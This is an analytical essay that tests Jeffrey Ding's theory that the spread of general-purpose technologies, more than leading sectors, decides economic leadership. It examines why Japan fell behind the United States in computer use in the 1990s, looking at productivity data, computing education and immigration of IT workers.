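# US computing education versus Japan as a precedent for US–China competition in AI

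## Two theories of how technology makes a country the leading economy

In the 1980s Japan led the world in much of electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States as the leading economy. Instead, Japan stagnated in the 1990s and the United States stayed ahead. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that using electronics mattered more to this outcome than making them. American firms across many industries adopted computers more widely than Japanese firms did, because the United States had trained many people to apply them. Ding draws a lesson from this case and two older ones for the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence.

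Ding (2021) set out the argument in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, which was followed in 2024 by an article in *International Studies Quarterly* and a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He wants to explain economic power transitions, in which one great power overtakes another as the most productive large economy. This definition excludes countries too small to contend for leadership, such as Switzerland, which today has a higher output per head than the United States, and Australia, which led the world in output per hour worked before the First World War. Ding cares about these transitions because economic leadership tends to come before military and political leadership, a pattern he takes from the historian Paul Kennedy.

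Ding's question is narrower than his titles suggest. He asks how technology made a country a great power, supposing that technology was the driving force. In an interview for *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a podcast from the European trade policy think tank ECIPE, he said he was not offering a complete explanation of why Britain, for example, became one.

### The leading-sector theory

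Scholars of international relations usually explain economic leadership by leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries built on a recent breakthrough, such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century or semiconductors in the 1980s. The political scientist Robert Gilpin gave a compact version of this explanation in *The Political Economy of International Relations* (1987). He drew on the economist Joseph Schumpeter and on the "product cycle", a model of how a new product is developed, spreads abroad and becomes routine.

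The sequence starts with a breakthrough that gives one country a new industry. Output grows quickly, the basic technique improves, and related industries develop. As long as foreigners cannot make the product, its makers can charge more than a competitive market would allow, and the country collects what Gilpin calls "technological rents" from other countries. These profits shrink as the technique spreads to competitors, who often have lower wages and newer factories. Growth in the industry levels off, and the old leader has to find another breakthrough or fall behind. Gilpin applies this sequence to two centuries of history: steam, iron and textiles for Britain, then steel, electricity and chemicals for Germany and the United States, then cars and consumer durables in the period of American dominance.

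Modelski and Thompson (1996), in *Leading Sectors and World Powers*, extended the pattern back to tenth-century China and tied it to a cycle of global wars. Thompson (2012) later restated the theory in *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*, arguing that a single lead economy monopolizes the introduction of radical innovations, earns monopoly profits from them, and loses its lead as others catch up. In a statistical study, he and Rafael Reuveny found that growth in the leader's leading sectors systematically drove growth in its whole economy. Ding does not dispute that the two move together, but he objects that this line of research establishes the cycles without investigating how the new industry lifts the national economy.

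### GPT diffusion theory

Ding's alternative starts from a different class of technology, the general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, finds uses in most industries and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. (Ding abbreviates the term to GPT, which is unrelated to OpenAI's models of that name.) A screw doesn't qualify because it always does the same job of fastening things together, even though nearly every industry uses it. Ding also excludes cotton textiles and cars, although both were enormous industries and appear on the usual lists of leading sectors. He does include machine tools, which in the mid-nineteenth century were never close to being any major country's largest industry.

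Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use across firms and industries. Ding means spread within one country, and firms must use the technology successfully, not just buy it. The electrification of factories shows why this matters. A steam-powered factory had one central engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who merely replaced that engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. Some then moved to "group drive", with separate motors for clusters of machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor, because engineers could then redesign the whole plant without regard to the shafts. Workers had to learn new skills, and factories needed an outside power supply, which depended on another invention, the steam turbine. The first dynamo fit for industrial use appeared in the 1870s, but the main boost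 to American manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

According to GPT diffusion theory, the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains the economic lead. Ding limits the theory to advanced economies, where firms can copy or license a foreign invention quickly, so inventing it first brings only a short advantage. He cites econometric work in which imitation explains more of the growth gaps among rich countries than innovation does. Electric power fits the theory well. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884. By 1900 the United States had ten times as many miles of electric tramway as Germany, its nearest competitor, and by 1913 more than twice the generating capacity in alternating current.

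### Where the theories disagree

According to Ding, the two theories differ on when the gains from a technology arrive, whether a country gets its edge from inventing or adopting it, and how many industries share in the growth. Each theory therefore implies a different kind of training.

| | Leading-sector theory | GPT diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Mostly early, while the new industry is growing fastest | Mostly late, after decades of adjustment |
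| What gives a country its edge | A monopoly on innovation | Wider and better adoption |
| Where growth occurs | In a few new industries | Across many industries, old ones included |
| Skills needed | Deep: outstanding scientists and inventors | Wide: many competent engineers |

The two theories are closer on timing than they appear in the table. Thompson grants that people need about a generation to absorb a radical new technology, and his chronology gives every leading sector a start-up phase before its high-growth phase. For British cotton and iron, start-up runs from 1740 to 1763 and high growth from 1763 to 1792. For the information industries, which he lists under the United States with a question mark, start-up runs from 1973 to 2000 and high growth from 2000 to 2030. A defender of the theory could use those dates to argue that Japan's strength in the 1980s came too early to be conclusive.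 But the theory would then be of little use for forecasting, because it would identify the leading country only after the fact.

Some versions of the leading-sector theory also count growth outside the new industries. Gilpin wrote that new industries spread growth through the rest of the economy, and Ding acknowledges that some writers include such spillovers in their definition of a leading sector. The theories still disagree about where most of the gain ends up. If most of it goes to the industry that makes the new technology, a country should compete for that industry, but if most of it goes to the users, a country can lose the industry and still end up ahead of its rivals.

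### Productivity and the arithmetic of breadth

Ding judges economic leadership mainly by productivity growth, because over the long run it largely determines how fast an economy can grow. The most inclusive measure is total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists calculate its growth as a remainder:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

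In a hypothetical economy, output grows by 4% a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1.5%, and a third of all income goes to the owners of capital. The extra capital accounts for one percentage point of growth and the extra labour for another. The remaining two points are growth in total factor productivity, which is growth that doesn't come from adding capital or labour. This remainder includes the effects of better technology, better management and any measurement errors.

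A second hypothetical example shows why a technology's spread across many industries can matter more than the rapid growth of one. If a new industry makes up 4% of the economy and grows by 10% in a year, it adds 0.4 percentage points to national growth. If a general-purpose technology raises growth by one percentage point across industries that make up half the economy, it adds 0.5 points. The new industry would have to grow by 12.5% to add as much.

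But if the new industry keeps growing at 10% while everything else grows at 2%, and its prices hold up, it will pass 5% of the economy in a little over three years and contribute just as much. Which case is typical is a question for economic history, and the evidence on the most famous leading sector, British cotton, favours Ding. Cotton output surged after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame, but textiles accounted for only a small part of the later rise in productivity and output per head, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Ding also cites Robert Fogel's classic study of American railroads, which found that they made no overwhelming contribution to what the economy could produce. Ding takes this to mean that hardly any technology has much effect on a national economy by itself,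 and that a general-purpose technology does so only through the improvements it sets off elsewhere.

For computers, the distinction is between IT-producing industries, which make computers, chips and software, and IT-using industries such as retail and banking, which rely heavily on them. The IT-using industries make up a much larger part of the economy. GPT diffusion theory therefore focuses on computerization, the transfer of tasks such as storing and handling information to computers, and on how far it has spread in offices, shops and factories that do not sell electronic products.

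### Why Ding singles out the training of engineers

Ding acknowledges that many things affect how quickly a technology spreads, but he concentrates on what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the education, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. Basic institutions such as secure property rights cannot explain much of the difference between the leading economies, because all of them have these institutions. Skills can differ, and they directly affect the slow part of the process, because a bank or a steel mill that buys a new machine still needs someone to fit it to the work, maintain it and adapt it as conditions change.

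Engineers also carry knowledge between the makers of a technology and its users. A new engineering discipline turns scattered experience into standard methods that people can teach, and graduates can take those methods into any industry. Makers then learn about problems that turn up in use and improve the technology. Standards bodies also help coordinate makers and users, but they depend on people with the relevant training, which is why Ding treats skill infrastructure as a useful indicator of the wider set of institutions. This makes the claim harder to test, because if engineering education goes together with good standards, mobile workers and competitive firms, any of these could explain why a country with more engineering education spreads technology faster.

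Ding's best example of the difference between deep and widespread skills is the chemical industry before the First World War. Germany had the better research chemists and by 1914 controlled 90% of world production of synthetic dyes. The United States was behind in chemical invention but was the first to establish chemical engineering as a discipline, and in Ding's account it gained the most once chemical processes had spread to other industries. They spread mostly after the war, so Germany's dominance in dyes never affected the balance of industrial power in the way leading-sector writers claim.

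He makes the same argument in his two earlier case studies. In the first industrial revolution, the general-purpose technology was iron machinery, and Britain had an unusually wide pool of mechanics who could build, repair and adapt it. France could buy British machines but lacked the mechanical skill to absorb them. Ding told ECIPE that average technical literacy mattered more than inventors like James Watt, and he rejected cheap coal as the deciding factor because the Netherlands also had access to it by the time the machinery was spreading. In the second industrial revolution, the United States overtook Britain. Ding attributes this to its broad base of mechanical engineers, who carried advances in machine tools from one industry to the next.

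The two mechanisms can operate in the same country at the same time. Ding concedes that a lead in invention can turn into a lead in adoption, since knowledge tends to spill over to neighbours first, and historians of electricity have found that countries with the most inventive electrical firms also electrified more easily. A country that led in both invention and adoption would support both theories, so it could not help decide between them. Japan is a more useful case because, on Ding's reading, it had the leading sectors but lacked the diffusion. If Japan had led in both and still failed to overtake the United States, the result would have counted against both theories. Japan's actual record is a serious problem for the view that dominating new industries is enough. It gives weaker support to GPT diffusion theory, because slow diffusion was only one of the things that might have held Japan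 back.

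## Japan led in making electronics, the United States in using computers

### The lead and the forecasts

In the 1980s Japan was pulling ahead in the industries that leading-sector theory treats as decisive. Its firms came to control 76% of the world market for DRAM, the chips that hold a computer's working memory. Ding reports in his thesis that American firms lost world market share in 35 of 37 categories of electronics between 1984 and 1990. The United States had a surplus in its computer trade with Japan in 1980 but a deficit of $6 billion by 1988. In 1990 Japan passed the United States in computer production.

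Many writers expected economic leadership to pass from the United States to Japan. Ezra Vogel described Japan as "number one" in 1979, and Paul Kennedy compared the United States of the 1980s with Britain a century earlier. Thompson calculated in 1990 that Japan's leading sectors had grown faster than America's over the previous three decades, and he identified Japan as the main competitor for world leadership. *Made in America*, a 1989 report by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology commission, drew on 550 interviews and visits to more than 200 companies. It argued that the United States was losing to Japan in eight manufacturing sectors, including consumer electronics, semiconductors and computers.

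These writers had the recent example of colour television in mind. In *The Japanese Challenge in High Technology*, a chapter from the mid-1980s, Okimoto recalled that by 1980 America's share of world production had fallen from 90% to under 30%, while Japan's had risen from almost nothing to over half. He was less sure that Japan would repeat this in high technology, where American producers still had the largest share of most markets. He also stressed that Japan's growth owed much to foreign inventions, which its firms had licensed, improved and used. By 1982 Japan had installed more than three times as many robots as the United States, so its later problems with computers did not come from a general difficulty in adopting new technology.

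### Japan stops catching up

Japan's total factor productivity was half the American level in 1955 and within 5% of it by 1991. It grew by 2.4% a year from 1983 to 1991, but by an average of only about 0.2% a year in the 1990s. By 2009 it had fallen to 83% of the American level. Japan's output per head also fell relative to America's, from 81% in 1990 to 73% in 2007, according to Ding's figures.

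These figures show that the 1980s forecasts were wrong, but not why Japan's growth stopped. Ding's explanation depends on where in the economy the two countries diverged.

### Where the gap opened

Computers were slow to raise productivity even in the United States. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which economists call the productivity paradox. As with electric motors, firms first had to reorganize their work around the new machines, and the internet later made computers more useful. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about a decade.

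According to Ding, Japan's IT-producing industries had an acceleration similar to that in the United States, but its IT-using industries fell far behind. He cites OECD figures from *Production and Use of ICT* (Pilat, Lee and van Ark, 2003). In the United States, IT-using services added just over 0.2 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in 1990–95 and more than 1.2 points in 1996–2000. In Japan, their contribution fell from just over 0.6 points to less than 0.2 between the same periods.

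An earlier OECD paper, Pilat and Lee's *Productivity Growth in ICT-producing and ICT-using Industries* (2001), gives a more detailed breakdown. Its figures differ somewhat from the later ones but agree in direction. They measure growth in output per person employed, in percentage points a year.

| | US, 1989–95 | US, 1995–99 | Japan, 1989–95 | Japan, 1995–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth, whole economy | 1.10 | 2.03 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
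| Contribution of manufacturing | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Contribution of IT-using services | 0.48 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| – wholesale and retail trade | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| – finance, insurance, property and business services | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

In the late 1990s American labour productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster than Japan's, and IT-using services account for almost all of the difference. Manufacturing, where Japan had its famous successes, accounts for only 0.1 points. This is good evidence for Ding's claim that using computers mattered more than making them.

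The American advantage was less widespread than he suggests, however. Finance and business services contributed about as much in Japan as in the United States, so nearly the whole difference came from wholesalers and retailers. They could have this effect because trade is a very large industry. *Why Was Japan Left Behind in the ICT Revolution?* (Fukao, Ikeuchi and colleagues, 2015) reports that distribution, including transport, accounted for 22.8% of all hours worked in Japan in 1995–2007, compared with 4.1% for the IT-producing industries.

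The table also understates Japan's productivity growth because it counts workers, not hours. Japanese working hours were falling as the country moved to a 40-hour week and part-time work spread. Total hours fell by 0.60% a year in 1995–2000, while the number of workers fell by only 0.18% (Fukao, Kim and Kwon, 2021, *The Causes of Japan's Economic Slowdown*). Adjusting for hours raises Japan's productivity growth to roughly 1.2%, against 1.8% for the United States, and cuts the gap by about half. The Japanese figures also stop in 1998, during a financial crisis. When shops lose customers but keep the same staff, their measured productivity falls regardless of the computers they use.

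Pilat and Lee warned that there was too little evidence to attribute the gains in these services directly to computers. They did find a large difference in computer use, with 65 personal computers per 100 people in the United States in 1999 and 25 in Japan. Ding writes that even South Korea overtook Japan in the rate of computer use during the 1990s, but the OECD counted only 16 computers per 100 people in Korea. He may be using a different measure, such as the share of people who used a computer, but his claim is too uncertain to rely on.

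Japan's figure was ordinary for a large rich country. Germany had 26 computers per 100 people, Britain 28 and France 22. The United States was the exception. Ding notes that European countries, like Japan, kept up with it in IT-producing industries but not in IT-using ones.

### Why Japanese shops and small firms bought less

Fukao, Ikeuchi and colleagues looked for the causes in about 22,000 yearly observations of individual Japanese firms from 1995 to 2007. They measured each firm's spending on hardware, software and IT services as a share of the value it added. The share averaged 6.6% in the largest quarter of firms and 5.0% in the smallest. They estimated that an extra yen of IT spending would raise output more at small firms than at large ones. This suggests that small firms could have made good use of more IT, but something was stopping them from buying it.

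Fukao and colleagues suggest several obstacles, including a lack of credit, a poorly developed market for outsourced IT services, and a shortage of computer specialists, most of whom preferred to work for large firms. Japanese retailing consisted largely of small shops, while large chains dominated in the United States, so these obstacles affected the industry where the gap was widest. The survey left out firms with fewer than 50 employees, so it missed the smallest shops. The obstacles include a shortage of skills, as Ding would expect, but also finance and the size of firms.

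Japan's productivity growth recovered after 2000. Ding cites a study by Fueki and Kawamoto, who adjusted for the business cycle and attributed the recovery to the spread of IT into more of the industries that use it. By their account, Japan followed the same path as the United States at least five years later. But Fukao, Ikeuchi and colleagues cite an estimate that IT-producing sectors generated about 70% of Japan's total factor productivity growth in 2000–2005. If that is right, the recovery came mostly from industries in which Japan was already strong and is much weaker evidence for late diffusion.

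### Did the United States win the next leading sector?

A defender of leading-sector theory can accept most of this evidence and still argue that Japan won the wrong industries, and that the United States stayed ahead because it won the next leading sector. In the 1990s the most profitable part of electronics moved from memory chips and televisions to software and chip design, where American firms led. Large companies had once made whole computers themselves. Now separate firms made the parts, and the firms that controlled the technical standards took much of the profit. Political economists call this arrangement "Wintelism", after Microsoft's Windows and Intel. Japan's big integrated business groups adapted badly to it.

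Ding replies that this still puts too much weight on the firms that produce the technology. Having Microsoft and Intel does not guarantee that a country's banks and shops will use computers well, and dominant producers can even slow the technology's spread. Both companies often restricted information about their future products, which made it harder for industries such as car making to develop uses for microelectronics. He adds that computers spread more widely when technology and regulation limited the power of the dominant firms.

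The OECD evidence supports him on the main point. Much of the American gain was in wholesale and retail trade, which should not have happened if the profits of software firms had driven growth. Australia had one of the smallest IT-producing sectors in the OECD, but its total factor productivity grew by 1.4% a year in the 1990s, slightly faster than America's. Australia and the United States were also the two notable cases of faster growth in IT-using services.

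Ding's reply does not fully answer the objection. Pilat and Lee thought firms adopting computers might benefit from being near software producers and service providers, even if they gained little from being near hardware makers. A strong software industry could therefore be one reason American shops used computers well. By the late 1990s the United States led in both software and computer use, so its recovery is compatible with both theories, unlike Japan's failure to overtake it.

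### Banks, weak demand and ageing

Ding's thesis tests two other explanations. The first is that military contracts gave American computing its advantage. Ding responds that this support mattered most in the early years, and that by 1955 demand for Bell's transistors from two telephone networks was already nearly ten times that from all military projects combined. The second is that Japan's form of capitalism suited small improvements better than radical inventions. He counters with a study of patents from 1963 to 1999, weighted by how often later patents cited them, in which Japan ranked second only to the United States. He does not test the financial crisis, weak demand or the ageing population, which are the explanations economists of Japan usually start with.

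Japanese share and property prices collapsed from 1990, and banks carried loans that borrowers could not repay throughout the decade. Outside government, health, education and housing, total factor productivity grew by 1.8% a year in 1973–90, then shrank by 0.1% a year in 1990–2000. Fukao, Kim and Kwon think the collapse and the financial crises of 1997–98 were probably a major reason for the decline. Productivity growth recovered to 0.8% a year in 2000–2007, once Japan had more or less dealt with the bad loans.

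Computers do not easily explain the timing of Japan's slowdown. Its productivity growth dropped around 1990, about five years before American growth took off. Growth fell in manufacturing, from 3.5% a year to 1.2%, as well as in the services that were slow to computerize. A firm that fails to adopt a new technology misses out on extra growth, but it does not usually lose the growth it already had.

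Finance also cannot fully explain the slowdown. Even in 2000–2007, with the banks repaired, growth was less than half its rate before 1990. Japan also kept investing overall. In *Explaining Japan's Unproductive Two Decades*, Fukao (2013) points out that the country's capital stock kept rising relative to its output after 1991, while its stock of IT equipment grew very slowly. The two explanations overlap, since a shortage of credit helped keep small firms from buying computers. Weak demand can also lower measured productivity directly, because idle staff and machines still count as inputs.

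Ageing affects output per head more than it affects productivity. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) compares growth in Japan and the United States from 1991 to 2019 on several measures.

| Growth a year, 1991–2019 | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Output per head | 0.76% | 1.63% |
| Output per adult aged 15–64 | 1.39% | 1.65% |
| Output per hour worked | 1.26% | 1.53% |
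| Output per worker | 0.65% | 1.49% |

Japan's output per head grew less than half as fast as that of the United States, but the difference was under 0.3 percentage points a year when measured per working-age adult or per hour. From 1998 to 2019, Japan's output per working-age adult grew slightly more, by 31.9% against 29.5%, although starting from a crisis year makes Japan's growth look better. Output per worker clearly does not lead to the same conclusion for Japan, although Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues write that it roughly does. It differs because more Japanese adults took jobs while average hours fell, which makes output per hour the better guide.

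So demography partly explains the decline in Japan's output per head relative to America's, which Ding uses as one sign of the failed transition. But ageing cannot explain the stall of the 1990s, because Japan's working-age population barely changed in that decade and started to shrink quickly only later. A smaller workforce also does not by itself lower total factor productivity.

### Kang on population and culture

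David Kang, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States. He makes the case in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of Ding's book with a reply by Ding. Kang puts the 1990s populations at 130 million for Japan and 350 million for the United States, so Japan would have needed about three times the American output per head to have an economy of equal size.

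Kang's figure for the US population is much too high. The census counted 249 million people in 1990 and 281 million in 2000, so Japan had a little under half the American population and would have needed roughly twice the American output per head to match the size of the US economy. Japan was still far from that, so Kang's point about total size holds.

Ding answers that he is interested in productivity among countries large enough to be great powers, and that Japan was one of them. He adds that in the early 1990s Japan's output per head peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%. These two figures cannot be on the same price basis, because with half the population, 85% of American output per head comes to a little over 40% of American total output. The 71% presumably uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was very strong, and it overstates how close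 Japan's economy came to the American one in size. Ding's argument about productivity is stronger. Japan had a smaller population than the United States throughout its rise from half of American productivity to 95%, so population does not explain why the rise ended.

Kang puts even more weight on culture, by which he means a country's politics, institutions and sense of urgency. He describes Japan as comfortable, inward-looking and unwilling to reform. He calculates that if Japan had grown by a normal 3% a year since 1990, its economy would have reached about $11 trillion by 2019 instead of $6.2 trillion. But its working-age population was shrinking by about 0.5% a year, so output per working-age adult would have had to grow by about 3.5% a year, more than twice the US rate. As evidence that Japan turned inward, Kang cites the fall in the number of Japanese students in the United States from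 46,497 in 2000 to 13,959 in 2023, though this happened long after productivity had stalled. Slow reform may well have prolonged the slowdown, but Kang does not show that complacency started it. Ding's reply does not answer the cultural argument.

### How much computer use can explain

Japan's own slowdown between 1973–90 and the 1990s was large, at 1.9 points a year. Pilat and Lee report two studies of American total factor productivity growth outside the IT-producing industries. Between the early and late 1990s, it rose by 0.3 points a year in one study and by 0.44 in the other. If computers caused all of that increase and Japan had matched it, Japan would have made up between a sixth and a quarter of its slowdown.

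Computer use can explain more of the difference between the two countries. Over the 1990s total factor productivity grew by 1.3% a year in the United States and 0.3% in Japan. It grew by 0.7% or 0.8% in Germany, France and Britain, which had about as many computers per person as Japan. The comparison is rough, because these countries differed from Japan in many other ways, but it suggests that low computer use accounts for at most about half of the American lead in productivity growth over Japan in that decade. The rest had causes particular to Japan, of which the financial crisis is the most likely. Computer use probably explains a larger share of the lead after 1995, when American retailers and wholesalers pulled ahead, and a small share in the first half of the decade, when Japan had already stopped catching up but the American gains had not yet begun.

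## How far computing education explains the American lead

Ding attributes the American lead in computer use to the number of people the United States trained to apply computers. American universities made computer science a separate discipline earlier than Japanese ones, and they probably taught it better. But the figures he relies on show a smaller lead in education than he suggests. When the American supply of computing specialists pulled far ahead of Japan's in the late 1990s, most of the difference came from immigration.

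### Computer science in American universities

Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, set up their computer science departments in 1965. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a computing laboratory in 1963 and added computer science to the name of its electrical engineering department in 1975. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, worked with its counterpart in electrical engineering to write model curricula for departments across the country. From the 1960s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded centres of excellence in computer science, whose skills spread to other universities and to companies.

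Ding argues in *Japan's Challenge in the Third Industrial Revolution*, a chapter of his thesis, that decentralization helped this system keep up with the technology. State governments could support links between their public universities and industry without waiting for the federal government. Leading engineering schools also let popular departments grow. *Academic Entrepreneurship*, Cole's (2013) comparison of computing education in the two countries, gives a late example from MIT, where the joint department voted to hire two computer scientists for every electrical engineer as students moved towards computing.

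In the 1980s, counts comparing American and Japanese engineers often left out American programmers, systems analysts and other computer specialists, even though their number had roughly doubled between 1970 and 1982. Many Americans believed, based on such counts, that Japan owed its manufacturing success to having more engineers, and President Reagan repeated the claim in two State of the Union addresses.

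### Degrees fell after 1986

Ding reports that the number of computer science bachelor's degrees awarded each year more than tripled between 1979 and 1989. Yearly figures from the US Education Department's statistics office, NCES (2018), confirm this but also show a large fall that his choice of dates hides.

| Academic year | Bachelor's degrees | Master's degrees | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
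| 1978–79 | 8,719 | 3,055 | 236 |
| 1985–86 | 42,337 | 8,070 | 344 |
| 1988–89 | 30,560 | 9,414 | 551 |
| 1995–96 | 24,506 | 10,579 | 869 |
| 2000–01 | 44,142 | 16,911 | 768 |
| 2003–04 | 59,488 | 20,143 | 909 |
| 2008–09 | 37,992 | 17,907 | 1,580 |

By 1995–96 the number of bachelor's degrees in computing was 42% below its peak ten years earlier, and it did not pass that peak until 2000–01. American retailers and wholesalers made their large productivity gains in the late 1990s, when universities were producing fewer new computing graduates than in the late 1980s.

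The fall in annual computing degrees does not refute Ding's argument, because the total pool of graduates kept growing and most people who graduated in 1986 were still working in 1996. American universities awarded about 490,000 bachelor's degrees in computing between 1970–71 and 1994–95, about 290,000 of them in the ten years to 1989. Computer use could have taken off a decade after the surge in training because firms needed that long to reorganize, as GPT diffusion theory would predict.

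It is harder to tell whether the growth in computing training caused the spread of computers or resulted from it. Computing degrees rose by 80% between 1995–96 and 2000–01, during the internet boom, and fell by more than a third between 2003–04 and 2008–09, after the boom collapsed. Students seem to have chosen computing when firms were hiring, so some of the growth in training probably resulted from the spread of computers.

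### Japanese universities

In 1975, the University of Tokyo, Japan's leading university, opened the department that Cole considers closest to an American computer science department. The university gives the same year in its own history. This was ten years after Stanford opened its department and the same year that MIT renamed its own. Ding is therefore mistaken in his most striking comparison, that the University of Tokyo had no separate computer science department until 1991, 26 years after Stanford. His source is Cole, who gives 1991 as the starting date of an undergraduate department of information and communication engineering.

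The evidence that Japanese universities taught computing badly is stronger. The Information Processing Society of Japan's 1997 model curriculum relied heavily on an American one from 1991, and its 2007 revision relied on an American one from 2001. Ding also reports that the national budget for university facilities was no higher in 1992 than in 1975, because extra money went to separate research centres. Rivalries between ministries kept universities from finding other funds, so they struggled to form partnerships with the company laboratories where much of the country's computing talent worked.

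Japanese universities also had too few trained computer scientists to staff the computing departments they expanded in the 1980s, so many hired retired executives from companies such as NEC and Fujitsu. These recruits knew mainframes, the large central computers that personal computers and networks were starting to replace. In 1991, the education ministry stopped requiring science and engineering students to spend two years on the liberal arts, which left universities with surplus lecturers they could not dismiss. Information technology was one of the few fields the ministry still allowed to expand, so universities moved some of these lecturers into it. By 1998, about a quarter of the 2,615 academics in these departments specialized in subjects that had little or nothing to do with computing.

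Ding blames central control for much of this, and Cole's account partly supports that view. Until 2006, the ministry fixed the number of students each engineering department could admit. But it left course content largely to the universities, and the older engineering departments did much to hold computing back. When Tokyo's engineering faculty gained control of its own quotas, the departments protected their shares. In 2012 the faculty still had 150 places for electrical and electronic engineers and 80 for information and communications.

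These failings do not easily explain why Japan used fewer computers than the United States. According to OECD figures for 1999, Japan had about as many personal computers per person as Germany, Britain and France, which did not share its problems with quotas and surplus lecturers. The six-year lag in curricula also matters less than it seems, because students who started a four-year degree under the 1997 curriculum graduated in 2001, after the United States had pulled ahead. Weak teaching before then could have done more harm.

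### Training inside Japanese firms

Japanese companies did much of the training that universities did not. Japanese software specialists widely believe that well over half of the country's software engineers had no formal education in the field and learned it at work, though Cole could find no comprehensive data. Even so, 53% of Japanese software engineers had a university degree of some kind in 2007, compared with 48% of American ones in 2008.

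In 2003, most American software engineers had no computing degree either. Although 85% had a degree in science or engineering, broadly defined, only 41% of those degree holders had one in computer or information sciences.

Ding reports that about 20% of software engineers in the United States had a graduate degree, twice the Japanese share. This is odd evidence for his theory that many competent engineers matter more than a few outstanding ones. Much of Cole's evidence for American superiority also concerns the top of the profession, such as university rankings and the companies that people with doctorates started, including Google and Sun. An advantage at the top fits the leading-sector theory at least as well as it fits Ding's.

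Japan's large computer makers had a system for producing competent programmers in large numbers. They set up "software factories", where they standardized tools, methods and training as Japanese firms had done in manufacturing. Michael Cusumano, a management scholar who studied these factories, writes in *The Puzzle of Japanese Software* (Communications of the ACM) that Japan produced and used an enormous amount of software and had the second-largest domestic market, after the United States. He was puzzled that it made so few software products to sell.

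Company training did not fully replace a university discipline, however. Large firms taught their own methods, and small firms struggled to attract specialists. Cole adds that a huge share of Japan's software engineers wrote and maintained custom programs for individual clients. A standard package can serve thousands of businesses, so Japan probably needed more programmers than the United States to computerize the same number of firms. Training more programmers or using more packages would have helped.

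### Graduates and immigrants

Ding's main evidence for a skills gap comes from *Going Soft*, a study by Arora, Branstetter and Drev (2013) of why Japan's IT industry declined. They estimated how many people became newly available for IT work each year in both countries. For the United States, they counted everyone who earned a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree in an IT subject, plus the foreign workers who entered computer-related jobs on H-1B visas, which are temporary permits for skilled workers. For Japan, they counted the same kinds of degrees and assumed that half of all newly admitted foreign researchers, engineers and staff transferred within companies worked in IT, which they considered far too generous to Japan.

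The American inflow was about 68% larger than Japan's in 1995 and nearly three times as large in 2001. Ding presents this as a skill gap that widened just as American computer use was pulling ahead. But neither he nor Arora and colleagues adjust the gap for population, and the United States had more than twice as many people as Japan.

| | 1995 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| American inflow as a multiple of Japan's | 1.7 | nearly 3 |
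| American population as a multiple of Japan's | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| American inflow per person as a multiple of Japan's | 0.8 | about 1.3 |

In 1995 Japan was therefore adding more IT workers per person than the United States. The United States took the lead per person only during the next six years, and Arora and colleagues attribute the widening gap largely to H-1B visas. In some of the later years, the United States brought in more IT specialists from abroad than it graduated at all levels combined. In 2001 it added nearly three times as many IT workers as Japan. If more than half of them came from abroad, American graduates numbered less than one and a half times Japan's total, and American universities were still producing fewer IT graduates per person than Japan.

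The count combines hardware and software subjects, so it could hide a Japanese shortage of software engineers in particular. It also measures how many people might enter IT work, not how many already do it, and many IT graduates take other jobs. It leaves out work that American firms sent abroad. Including that work would widen the gap, because Japanese firms sent abroad perhaps only 5–10% as much, even in the mid-2000s.

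Ding counts immigration as part of the American advantage. He quotes Arora and colleagues, who thought that relatively few of the immigrants were top software designers and most did routine programming. A larger supply of routine programmers may also have made the best designers more productive. This fits Ding's claim that a wide pool of ordinary skill matters. Good American universities attracted some of the immigrants, but a country that wants to copy this advantage needs an open visa system as well as more computer science courses.

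### A shortage of people or a lack of demand

Arora and colleagues followed 133 American and 77 Japanese listed IT companies from 1983 to 2004. They measured innovation by patents and by how much investors valued research spending, and did not study how widely businesses used computers. For a given amount of research spending, Japanese firms obtained 70% more patents than American firms in 1983–88, but 20% fewer in 2000–04. Japanese firms lost ground in semiconductors and computer hardware, where new inventions increasingly depended on software, and caught up in consumer and other electronics, which depended on it least.

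These results concern IT-producing industries, which Ding considers less important than IT-using ones. They also suggest that Japan did worse in IT production than he says. Arora and colleagues cite industry figures in which American makers of computers and electronic components sharply overtook their Japanese rivals in total factor productivity during the 1990s. If a shortage of software skills caused this, the shortage could also have led Japan to lose its leading sectors, and a leading-sector theorist could accept the whole account.

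To test whether a lack of skills was the problem, Arora and colleagues compared two explanations. Japanese firms that couldn't find enough software engineers at home would probably have done their software research abroad, while firms whose managers undervalued software would probably have neglected it everywhere. Software made up 6% of the patents that Japanese firms developed in Japan but 24% of those they developed in the United States, compared with about 17% for American firms there. This supports the shortage explanation.

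Cole objects that the two groups of patents are not comparable. The US patent office granted all of them, and applications there cost more for foreign inventors, so firms chose carefully which Japanese inventions to file. Firms may also have used their American laboratories for products aimed at buyers outside Japan, which could have contained more software for reasons unrelated to staffing. The test gives some support to the shortage explanation but does not rule out bad management.

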